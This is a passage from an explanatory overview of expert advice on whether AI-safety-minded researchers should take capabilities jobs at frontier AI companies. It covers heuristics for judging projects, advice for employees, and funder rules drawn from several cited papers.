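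A company that kept all its methods secret could still start a race by releasing an impressive product. For example, OpenAI researchers published the basic technique of RLHF in 2017, but the public excitement and new investment came from a product released more than five years later.

Another expert proposed judging a project by whether it removes an obstacle to AGI. Making the training of large models more efficient would count, while most academic machine learning and student projects would not. The expert advised people to avoid work that removes these obstacles, even if it would help their careers, unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards. The expert recommended talking to others before pursuing alignment projects that also affected these obstacles, but expected most of those conversations to end in going ahead. This rule is more useful than avoiding everything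 called capabilities, because it identifies the small amount of work likely to change when AGI arrives.

The experts disagreed about how much one researcher affects progress. One noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only one part in 6,000. A second replied, in effect, that a few exceptional people account for a large share of progress. Both can be right, so the rule is stricter for the most talented researchers.

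Several gave advice for people who take these jobs anyway:

- Keep friends who worry about AI risk, because colleagues can slowly change a person's views without ever giving a good argument.
- Avoid becoming so dependent on the salary that leaving is too hard.
- Do the job well and speak up when the company acts badly, since managers listen more to strong performers.
- Be especially wary of raising money or creating excitement for a company, unless its leaders share your views on safety.

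One expert favoured capabilities jobs at large companies if the jobs helped those companies trust one another. But the expert thought an employee with an insight that would bring AGI forward by six months should probably keep it to themselves.

Funders can set rules too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says they should be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its method would help malicious or irresponsible people. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) would fund only projects whose correlation with capabilities, measured by Ren and colleagues' method, is below a fixed limit. But that method compares finished models' scores on a benchmark, so funders can't use it to determine how much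 a new project will help someone train the next model, or to score projects without a suitable benchmark.

After its collection of advice, 80,000 Hours became more cautious about jobs at frontier AI companies. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024), it attributed this to events over the previous year. Its overall view was "it's complicated", because the answer depended on the company, the role and the type of work, but it still thought that some people should take these jobs.
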